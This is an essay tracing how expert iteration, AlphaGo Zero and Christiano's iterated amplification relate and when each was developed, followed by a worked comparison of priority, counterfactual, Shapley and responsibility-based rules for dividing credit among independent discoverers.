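Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration at University College London (UCL). Their program combines an apprentice, a neural network that suggests moves at once, with an expert, a search that explores many continuations before choosing. Training repeats four steps:

1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
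2. In each position, the expert searches ahead and finds a move that is usually better than the apprentice's first suggestion.
3. A new apprentice learns to imitate the expert's choices.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's next searches, which makes the expert stronger too.

They tested the method on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Their expert used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many games and concentrates on promising moves. With a network to guide it, the search won 97% of games against the same search without one. The network made the search half as fast, but doubling the unguided search's simulations raised its win rate only to 56%. The final program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both ran 10,000 search iterations per move.

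DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used the same loop for Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started it from random play. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger version, trained for 40 days, reached an Elo rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger player wins about 75% of the time, so the search still found far better moves than the network did alone.

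### A person helped by copies of the model

A Go program can search for winning moves because the rules determine who has won, but no such rule exists for choosing the better of two plans for a city's buses. Iterated amplification therefore replaces the search with a person. In the version that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested, the loop runs as follows:

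1. A person receives a question and breaks it into easier ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model learns to produce that combined answer directly.

The person can then answer harder questions with the improved copies, and the model learns from those answers. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, which saves the person time.

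Christiano's October 2016 post *Capability amplification* gives an example. Someone has twenty seconds to find out whether table salt or sugar dissolves better in water, a question the model can't answer directly. They ask it how much of each will dissolve in a litre, and it answers 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar. From those figures, the person can conclude that sugar is nearly six times as soluble.

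The 2018 paper describes iterated amplification as "very similar" to expert iteration. Christiano and colleagues say the key difference is that their method has no external objective. Expert iteration searches for moves that win under rules somebody has written down, whereas in amplification the standard for a good answer is implicit in how the person divides the question and combines the answers to its parts.

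Without an outside score, mistakes can accumulate. One of the paper's test tasks uses a fixed rule that moves each of 64 items to a new position, and asks where an item will be after the rule is applied many times. To find its position after 12 steps, the coordinator asks where it will be after six steps, and then where an item at that position will be after six more. Suppose the model gets 1% of the easiest questions wrong, those with two or three steps, and afterwards reproduces its training answers exactly. Each longer question depends on correct answers to two questions with about half as many steps, so if errors are independent, the model will get about 15% of questions with 32 to 63 steps wrong. In a Go program, by contrast, lost games reveal some of the mistakes.

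This didn't happen in the experiments. On five tasks of this kind, the model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. The coordinator had to demonstrate its part only 6,000 to 24,000 times per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

But the coordinator was a short program written for each task, not a person. The results are good evidence that the loop can be stable without an outside score. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results are not evidence about whether people can break up interesting real-world questions.

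### The dates

In December 2014, Christiano informally described the loop using an assistant, Arthur, who learns from the judgements of an overseer, Hugh. Hugh can ask Arthur for help, which makes the pair a smarter overseer than Hugh alone, and Arthur then learns from the pair. In the 2016 post, Christiano defined the amplification step more carefully and noted that he had previously called it "bootstrapping" or "policy amplification". Christiano (2017) used "bootstrapping" again in slides from that January, which also link to a code repository for the project.

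| Date | Game-playing research | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | | Christiano describes an overseer who gets help from the assistant being trained |
| October 2016 | | Christiano defines capability amplification |
| January 2017 | AlphaGo Master, an early program using AlphaGo Zero's algorithm, beats top professionals 60–0 | Christiano's slides on bootstrapping rewards |
| May 2017 | The UCL group publishes expert iteration | |
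| October 2017 | DeepMind publishes AlphaGo Zero | Christiano compares it with amplification |
| October 2018 | | First paper with experiments on iterated amplification |

The UCL and DeepMind work is an unusually well-documented case of concurrent discovery. In a footnote, Anthony and colleagues explain that their first version came out after DeepMind had submitted its paper but before that paper was published. AlphaGo Master's public victories confirm that DeepMind had the algorithm working about four months before the UCL paper appeared, though the method was not yet public.

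The footnote also shows why the parts need separate dates. The first UCL version had only a network that suggests moves. The group later added a value network, which estimates who is winning, and published it after DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero paper. They write that they had developed it before that paper came out. That is plausible, but their statement is the only evidence we have for the date of this part.

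Both methods also train the network to match how the search divided its simulations among the possible moves. If the search spends 7,000 of its 10,000 simulations on one move and 3,000 on another, the network learns to give them probabilities of 70% and 30%. A 2014 project on Atari games, which both papers cite, had trained its network only on the move the search finally chose. Training on the proportions has an obvious advantage, because the network can learn when two moves are almost equally good. The dates rule out copying between UCL and DeepMind, so the two groups must have made this improvement separately.

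### Whether amplification influenced the game programs

Christiano's idea came first, but neither game-playing paper cites his work, and there is no documented evidence that it influenced them. DeepMind researchers co-wrote the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences with him, so people at the company could have heard about amplification. This is weak evidence of influence, since the game-playing literature already accounts for every part of AlphaGo Zero's loop.

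Influence in the other direction is easier to show. The 2017 papers came too late to inspire the 2014 and 2016 posts, but the 2018 paper cites both 2017 papers and uses them to explain its method. Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced the program in *AlphaGo Zero* on 18 October. *Nature* published *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* the next day, and Christiano posted *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that same day, calling the program "a nice proof-of-concept of a promising alignment strategy".

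Christiano doesn't claim there that DeepMind took anything from him. But someone who read only that sentence might conclude that AlphaGo Zero began as an alignment project, which would be relabeling it after the fact.

The post is also unreliable about how AlphaGo Zero works. In *fig's shortform*, a LessWrong reader compares it with DeepMind's paper and finds two problems. Christiano's wording suggests that the networks were trained first and the search added afterwards, and he mentions "rollouts", quick simulated games that AlphaGo Zero's search doesn't use. Both descriptions better fit the original AlphaGo, which used search when it played but not when it learned, and so didn't have the loop. A historian who relied on the post could therefore trace the loop to the wrong program.

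### Policy iteration and programs that learn from search

The loop is a version of policy iteration, which Ronald Howard described in a 1960 book on dynamic programming. Policy iteration alternates between estimating how well the current policy does from each situation and changing the policy to choose the actions with the best estimated results. In a small problem, a computer can store the results for every situation in a table. Go has far too many positions for a table, so a network has to generalize from the positions it was trained on.

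Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's training as policy iteration, with search as the improvement step. Anthony and colleagues show that a simpler search would turn their method, expert iteration, into a known form of policy iteration. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that the newer method improves a policy by looking many steps ahead, while standard policy iteration usually looks only one step ahead.

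Programs that learn from their own search date back to at least 1959, when Arthur Samuel began describing a checkers program that adjusted its evaluation of a position to agree with what it found by looking further ahead. DeepMind's paper cites Samuel's later work on checkers and *Bootstrapping from game tree search* (2009). Christiano also called amplification "bootstrapping" early on, but he dropped the name partly because the word already had so many uses.

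Expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero were therefore developed independently but drew on the same earlier work. It is harder to say whether Christiano's idea also drew on that work. Christiano and colleagues compare both expert iteration and their own method to dynamic programming, but they did so four years after he first described the loop. His 2016 post doesn't mention policy iteration. He could have reached the loop by asking how a person might supervise an assistant more capable than they are, and noticed the connection later.

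### The safety argument

Of the five levels of comparison, the two methods match most closely at the level of the algorithm. Both alternate between improving a policy through a slow process and training a model to reproduce the result quickly. They differ in what makes the slow version better, and the argument for safety depends on that difference.

Repeating an improvement step leads toward a policy that the step can't improve any further. Christiano argues that if every improvement keeps the system aligned with what people want, the final policy should be both powerful and aligned. He writes that tree search wouldn't meet this condition if it pursued a simple goal in the real world, but that letting an already well-intentioned system think for longer might. He therefore wanted to replace tree search, the part of expert iteration that makes it work so well in Go.

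Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected that a system made of aligned parts isn't necessarily aligned. Together, the parts might carry out an optimization algorithm that none of them understands, so none could tell whether the system was using it for good or evil. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* objected that training a model to imitate the amplified answers isn't safe by default either. The 2018 experiments tested whether the loop could learn, using tasks where every answer was easy to check, so they don't resolve these objections.

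Another commenter pointed out that a simulated game of Go has a winner even when both sides play randomly, so the program always gets some information from outside itself. The person who replied, apparently Christiano, agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" for this reason and more likely to be stable, and added that this had partly motivated the experiments.

Alignment research shares any credit for the loop with a long line of earlier work. The proposal to run the loop without a written objective is more likely to be a distinct contribution, and neither of the 2017 game-playing papers contains it.

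### What reasoning models inherited

The companies with the strongest models in 2026 publish little about how they train them, so most of the evidence about reasoning models comes from open projects. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model is one of the most detailed sources. R1's main training used GRPO, a variant of PPO, with answers checked by rules. GRPO belongs to the same family as REINFORCE, an older method that adjusts a policy directly according to its rewards, and doesn't descend from iterated amplification or expert iteration. Expert iteration had clearly beaten REINFORCE at Hex.

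DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search, naming AlphaGo and AlphaZero as its inspiration. It dropped the method because text has far more possible continuations than a board game and because a reliable value network was hard to train.

Another stage of R1's training is much closer to expert iteration. DeepSeek had a partly trained model write many solutions, kept the good ones, and used about 600,000 of them as examples for further training. A model that solves a problem on 20% of its attempts has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 16 tries, so the model combined with a reliable checker does much better than the model does in a single attempt. Training on the successes then corresponds to the apprentice's imitation.

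DeepSeek calls this step rejection sampling and doesn't trace it to the UCL paper. STaR, a 2022 method that trains a language model on its own successful reasoning, does cite expert iteration as an inspiration. DeepSeek's 2025 work on proving theorems also uses the term "expert iteration" for a similar loop, in which a proof-checking program selects which attempts to keep.

These methods depend on an outside check of the answer, which iterated amplification was designed to do without. The clearest documented descendant of iterated amplification is a 2021 OpenAI project that summarized whole books. A model summarized short passages, then summarized the summaries, and people judged the results at each level without reading the entire book. The researchers described this as a specific form of iterated amplification, with a fixed way of dividing the task.

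## Dividing credit among several discoverers

Expert iteration had two independent discoverers and a precursor in policy iteration, and an alignment researcher had described a similar loop years earlier. Even with the full history, dividing the credit requires a rule. Several rules exist, and they can lead to very different divisions, so it helps to decide beforehand what the credit is for.

Suppose a technique yields 10 units of benefit a year, and we count the benefit over ten years. Group A publishes it at the start. Group B is working on it independently and would finish two years later. The world gets 100 units, but would have got 80 without A.

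### The priority rule

Under the priority rule, A gets credit for all 100 units and B gets none. Merton described the norm behind this rule in 1957 to explain why scientists fight so hard over who was first. The only property they have in a discovery is recognition for making it, so giving that recognition to someone else feels like theft.

The philosopher Michael Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that the rule spreads researchers across projects in a way that benefits society. Suppose one project has a 60% chance of producing a discovery and another has 30%, and everyone on a project is equally likely to get there first. If twelve scientists all join the better project, each has a 5% chance of the credit, while the first to switch to the other would have a 30% chance. They stop switching when eight work on the better project and four on the other, because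 everyone's chance is then 7.5%. A rule that rewarded effort or talent would give them less reason to leave the crowded project.

Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, object that no central body awards this credit. Individual scientists credit whoever they associate with a discovery, and that person may not have been first. For example, Thomas Schelling is famous for a checkerboard model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, but James Sakoda had published a more general model in the previous issue of the same journal, based on dissertation work from twenty years earlier. Schelling's later book brought his ideas to many more readers. In Rubin and Schneider's simple model, well-connected scientists accumulate credit for multiple discoveries even when nobody is biased and everyone is equally skilled. A small research community with few ties to the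 mainstream could lose credit in the same way.

Romero (2017) adds that a rule that gives little or no reward for coming second discourages scientists from repeating each other's work. Such a rule also discourages independent rediscovery, which is useful evidence that an idea is sound.

Researchers who come second lose less credit than the rule implies. Hill and Stein found that the losing paper in a race to publish a protein structure got 21% fewer citations than it would have if it had won, leaving it with 44% of the pair's total. Reputation also affected the split. Well-known laboratories got 65% of the citations when they beat little-known ones, but only 46% went to a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one.

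### The counterfactual difference

The counterfactual rule credits each group with the value of the actual world minus the value of the world without that group. A gets 100 − 80 = 20 units for being two years early. B gets 100 − 100 = 0, so nobody gets credit for the other 80 units.

The best argument for this rule is that it leads people to the right decision about what to work on. Suppose A's researchers could instead have worked on something else worth 30 units. If they knew about B, they should have chosen the other work, because the total would then have been 80 + 30 = 110 units instead of 100. A rule that credited them with more than 30 units for the original technique would have led them to the worse choice.

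B's work gets zero credit only in hindsight. If A's chance of failing had been 50% when B began, B's work would have been worth 40 units in expectation, since it would have supplied 80 units half of the time. A funder who refuses to support a second team because second teams usually get no counterfactual credit is making a mistake, since the second team also insures against the first one failing.

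### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides the whole benefit among the contributors. Imagine that they join one at a time, and credit each with the increase in total value when they join. The order is arbitrary, so average over every possible order. If $v(S)$ is the value that a set $S$ of contributors would produce without the others, and $S_i$ is the set that joined before contributor $i$, then $i$'s share is

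$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(S_i\cup\{i\})-v(S_i)\big],$$

where $n$ is the number of contributors. If A joins first, A adds 100 and B adds nothing. If B joins first, B adds 80 and A adds 20. The averages are 60 for A and 40 for B.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends the Shapley value to people who want to do as much good as they can, and gives two main kinds of case against the counterfactual rule. One is the invention of calculus, for which the counterfactual rule gives Newton and Leibniz little or no credit, while the Shapley value gives them half each.

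Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P needs $2,000 and produces 15 units, while projects Q and R need $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If both donors fund P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, since P would have failed if either had not contributed. If one funds Q and the other funds R, each has a counterfactual impact of only 10. Two donors trying to maximize their own counterfactual impact might therefore choose P, although Q and R together produce 20 units. Shapley values favour Q and R, because each donor's share is 10 for funding them and 7.5 for funding P.

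The rule also has a mathematical argument in its favour. It is the only way of dividing a total that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total.
- Contributors who are interchangeable get equal shares.
- A contributor who would add nothing to any group gets nothing.
- When two separate benefits are combined, each contributor's share is the sum of their shares in the two.

The condition that contributors who add nothing get no credit can't be derived from the other three, although Sempere suggests it could be. Dividing all the credit equally among everyone present satisfies those three and still rewards people who did nothing.

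Critics reply that the Shapley value can mislead decision-makers. If Bob has already given his $1,000 to P and can't take it back, Alice can add 15 units by completing P or 10 by funding Q. If she went by her Shapley value of 7.5 for completing P, she would wrongly choose Q. Derek Parfit had made a similar objection to judging acts by each person's share of a total. Defenders answer that an irreversible payment is part of the situation, so Alice should be the only contributor in the calculation. Her Shapley value for completing P is then 15, the same as her counterfactual impact.

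This answer works, but accepting it means granting that the counterfactual rule was right for Alice's decision. The original example is also less damaging to that rule than it looks, because Alice and Bob have the same goal. If they can talk, they can compare the joint plans and see that 20 is more than 15. Shapley shares are most useful when people can't coordinate like this, or when they are dividing credit for something already finished.

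### Degree of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, both computer scientists, wanted to measure how critical a cause was to an outcome. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), define a cause's degree of responsibility as

$$\frac{1}{N+1},$$

where $N$ is the smallest number of other facts we would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, every vote for the winner was critical, so each of those voters has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote mattered, and each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

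The measure applies only to yes-or-no outcomes. If the outcome is "the technique is available by year three", and B did finish its version after two years, the technique would have been available even without A. A becomes critical after one change, the removal of B, so A's responsibility is 1/2. By the same reasoning, B's is also 1/2. For the outcome "the technique is available in year one", A's responsibility is 1 and B's is 0.

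The answer changes if B read A's paper and gave up. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's perfectly aimed rock arrives too late to hit anything. Billy's throw didn't cause the bottle to break, so his responsibility is 0. A rival who stopped work is in Billy's position, however close it was to the result. Suzy's responsibility is 1 if we may imagine a world where she doesn't throw and Billy misses anyway, and 1/2 if we may not. That world is odd if Billy never misses. Assuming that B would have given up even if A had published nothing is just as odd, so 1/2 is the better figure for A.

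Unlike Shapley shares, degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to a fixed total. In the close election, the six winning voters' degrees add up to 6. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) attributes this difference to purpose, since the degree of responsibility is meant to be comparable across cases, while a Shapley share compares the people within a single case. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports research finding that the degree of responsibility roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

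The measure is weak here because it ignores how much good each contribution did. A technique that saved ten lives and one that saved a million would get the same score. Chockler and Halpern also admit that it gives a score of 1 both to a lone voter who decides an election 1–0 and to each of the hundred voters on the winning side of a 100–99 result, although the hundred might reasonably feel less responsible.

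### Adding a common ancestor

Now suppose that neither A nor B could have succeeded without an earlier paper by group C. C's paper produces no benefit until someone builds on it. C and A together are worth 100 units, C and B together are worth 80, and A and B without C are worth nothing.

The three could join in six orders. C adds 100 units in three of them, 80 when it joins after B but before A, and nothing in the two where it comes first, so its average is 380 ÷ 6, or about 63.3. A adds 100 in one order, 20 in two and nothing in the rest, for an average of about 23.3. B adds 80 in only one order, for an average of about 13.3.

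| Rule | A, before adding C | B, before adding C | A, after adding C | B, after adding C | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority, for the technique itself | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Counterfactual difference | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Shapley value | 60 | 40 | 23.3 | 13.3 | 63.3 |
| Responsibility for "available by year three", if B finished | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

C also has priority for its own discovery, which the table doesn't count. The counterfactual credits, which totaled only 20 units before, now total 120, more than the technique was worth.

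C's Shapley share is large because A and B can partly replace each other and nobody can replace C. In a similar example from Sempere, an employer has one vacancy and three equally good applicants. The employer's share of the job's value is 75%, and each applicant's is about 8%.

But few earlier contributors are irreplaceable. Suppose that without C, others would have supplied the same groundwork after five years, and A or B could then have finished the technique at once. C's share falls from 63.3 to 30, while A's rises to 40 and B's to 30. Anyone who gives control theorists most of the credit for the KL penalty because their mathematics came first needs to estimate how long others would have taken to derive the same mathematics.

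### Who is counted, and for how long

Shapley shares also depend on how many rivals there are. Suppose that $m$ groups, instead of only B, would each have finished after two years. Ignoring C again, A's share is

$$20+\frac{80}{m+1}.$$

A gets the 20 units that only it could provide, and all the groups, including A, split the other 80 equally. A gets 60 with one rival, 46.7 with two and 28 with nine. As the number of rivals grows, A's share approaches its counterfactual credit of 20. This rule therefore also depends on an estimate of who else was close, which is already hard to make when dating a rediscovery.

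Merging or splitting groups has a similar effect. If we count C's groundwork as two papers by different people, both indispensable, their combined share rises from 63.3 to 80 and A's falls from 23.3 to 13.3, even though the history is the same. Sempere found the same problem in an example about vaccination in an Indian state. When he counted the government as one body, a charity that sent reminders spent $0.40 for each vaccination in its Shapley share. When he counted ten government agencies, all of them necessary, the figure was $2.20.

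No list of contributors is neutral. A historian of RLHF could count laboratories, papers or people, and could go back as far as the invention of probability. Whoever divides the credit should fix the list before calculating shares, at a level of detail that suits the question, so a funder comparing laboratories should count laboratories.

The number of years matters as well. A's counterfactual credit stays at 20 units however long we count, but the total keeps growing.

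| Years counted | Total benefit | A's counterfactual credit | A's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 20 (40%) | 35 (70%) |
| 10 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 60 (60%) |
| 20 | 200 | 20 (10%) | 110 (55%) |

Over a long enough period, a two-year lead is a tiny part of the total, so A and B have nearly equal Shapley shares. People who disagree about whether a discovery "changed everything" or "only saved two years" may be judging it over different periods.

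The Shapley value is less sensitive than the counterfactual rule to errors in the estimated delay. If B might have needed between six months and five years, A's counterfactual credit over ten years ranges from 5 to 50 units, while its Shapley value ranges only from 52.5 to 75. This is convenient when the delay is a guess, but it doesn't justify using the Shapley value to answer a question about the delay.

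### Counting a benefit twice, or not at all

Counterfactual credits don't add up to the total benefit because each is calculated by removing one group and leaving the others in place. When two groups can replace each other, removing either changes little, so most of the benefit goes uncredited. When both are necessary, removing either destroys the whole benefit, so each can claim all of it.

Double counting is easy to miss because every claim may be correct. Suppose a new training method needs a dataset and an algorithm, and other people, working on both at the same time, would have produced each one two years later. Without the original dataset, the original algorithm or both, the method would have arrived two years late. The dataset's creators can truthfully say they saved two years, and so can the algorithm's. A funder who supported both and adds up their reports will claim four years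 when the real figure is two.

The same mistake can make a charity look more cost-effective than it is. Sempere imagines that saving one life requires four parties to spend $5,000 each. Each can say that it saved a life for $5,000, but saving another life in the same way would cost $20,000.

To avoid this, a funder can estimate the joint counterfactual, which is what the world would have lost without any of the groups. In the invented case, the joint difference made by A and B is 100 units, although their separate differences add up to 20. With the dataset and the algorithm, the joint difference is two years. The Shapley value is one way to divide the joint difference among the groups. Adding up the separate claims gives a meaningful total only if the groups didn't depend on each other and couldn't have replaced each other.

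### Matching the rule to the purpose

For prizes and citations, priority is a sensible default. Dated documents can usually show who was first, but nobody can use them to check a Shapley share. The rule also gives researchers a reason to publish quickly. But a reference list can include more than one name, so a writer who credits A as first can easily add that B found the technique independently. Citations also tell readers where a method came from, which requires naming the work the researchers actually used, and that may not be the earliest.

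A grant should go where it will make the most difference, so funders should apply the counterfactual rule to future work. They need to consider what the applicants would do without the money and who else is likely to solve the problem. Past credit matters only as evidence on those two questions. Other funders may give more or less to a project once someone else supports it. A funder can take their plans as given if those plans are fixed. Otherwise, it should include their response in its estimate or agree on a joint plan with them.

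Judging a research style requires the joint counterfactual for everyone who worked in it. If A and B both did the kind of mathematical work that MIRI favoured, a world without that style would have lost all 100 units. If B was an ordinary machine learning laboratory, a world without that style would have lost 20. Crediting each group in the style with its separate counterfactual contribution would miss this difference. Shapley shares help when several styles contributed to one result and the shares must add up, for instance when a foundation reports what each of its programmes achieved.

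Blame depends partly on what people knew. The counterfactual rule is a poor guide to blame because it assigns none to anyone when enough people do the same harmful thing. Sempere imagines ten people who each release a copy of a dangerous model. Together they cause 10 million units of harm, but any one of them would have caused the same harm alone. Each person's counterfactual harm is therefore zero, whereas the Shapley value assigns 1 million units to each.

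Chockler and Halpern account for what people knew by defining a degree of blame, which is the responsibility someone should have expected to bear, given what they believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But if they all thought the bullet was equally likely to be in any rifle, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

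Suppose a laboratory publishes a technique it knows will do harm by year three, and believes there is a 50% chance that a rival will independently publish the same technique by then. If the rival does, the laboratory's responsibility will be 1/2; otherwise it will be 1. Its degree of blame is therefore 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. Even if it had been certain that the rival would publish, its blame would have been 1/2. On this account, the defence that "someone else would have done it", which came up in the dispute over RLHF, reduces blame but can't remove it.

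That figure is only part of a moral judgement, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives that were open to the person. They also note that judges may care more about what a defendant should have known than about what the defendant did know. American law often doesn't use fractions at all. If two people break a $100 bottle together and one of them has no money, the owner may be able to recover the full $100 from the other.

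### Ideas that were right but had no influence

An alignment paper that influenced nobody earns no counterfactual credit for a later technique that resembles its proposal, though it may deserve recognition for coming first. Its Shapley value is usually zero too, unless developers would have found the paper and used it if their own approach had failed.

The paper can also be evidence that its writer is good at judging which problems will matter. This is different from credit for the technique, because the benefit came from other people's work. A funder or student deciding whose next idea to take seriously would still want to know about it, especially if the writer saw the problem before any system had it.

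Any group can look impressive if we count only its hits. Suppose a group makes twenty proposals and each has a 10% chance of resembling some later technique by luck. The chance of at least one resemblance is about 88%, and a looser standard of resemblance would make it higher.

Counting the misses can reverse the conclusion. Suppose 40% of proposals from a group with good judgement later prove right, compared with 20% from an ordinary group. By Bayes' rule, each hit doubles the odds that the group has good judgement, and each miss multiplies them by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Starting from even odds, one hit gives 2 to 1. One hit and three misses give 0.84 to 1, so the full record is slight evidence against good judgement. Four hits and six misses give about 2.8 to 1. These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to find, but with any reasonable choice each miss would lower the odds.

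A reviewer could get a fair count by starting from a list the group wrote before the results were known, such as a research agenda, and judging every item by the same standard. Critics who remember only the failed proposals need to do the same. The reviewer also has to decide how to count proposals that nobody has tried. Counting them all as misses would be unfair to a group whose ideas needed systems that didn't exist yet, but leaving them all out would excuse a group whose ideas were too vague to try.

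A correct prediction is better evidence when it was specific and informed people disagreed with it at the time. Predicting a problem that many researchers had already noticed shows little beyond ordinary competence. A remedy that works for the reason its writer gave is also stronger evidence than one that merely looks similar, so the level at which two ideas match matters here too.

### A form for recording a verdict

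A verdict on credit is easier to check if the judgements behind it are listed separately. The table applies a short form to the race between the Irvine and Leiden teams to solve the structure of the same protein complex, to assess how much Irvine's work changed what biologists had.

| Entry | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Level of match | Which of problem, objective, guarantee, algorithm and working system agree | Same problem and essentially the same structure |
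| Route | The relation between the two pieces of work, and the best evidence for it | Concurrent discovery; both teams uploaded their results before either was public |
| Estimated delay, with range | How much later others would have got there, including any chance of "never" | Nine weeks; perhaps four months if competition had hurried Leiden |
| Rule used | The rule, its purpose, and who and how many years it counts | Counterfactual difference, to measure the effect on other biologists; two teams |
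| Confidence | How sure the reviewer is, and what evidence would change the verdict | High; records showing that Leiden had seen Irvine's structure early would change it |

The reviewer should base the confidence entry on the least certain of the other entries, and name that entry. A reviewer may be certain about the route but have almost no idea about the delay. When two reviewers disagree about the credit, they can compare their forms line by line. If they differ only in the rule, more historical research won't settle the disagreement, and they should discuss what purpose they want the credit to serve.
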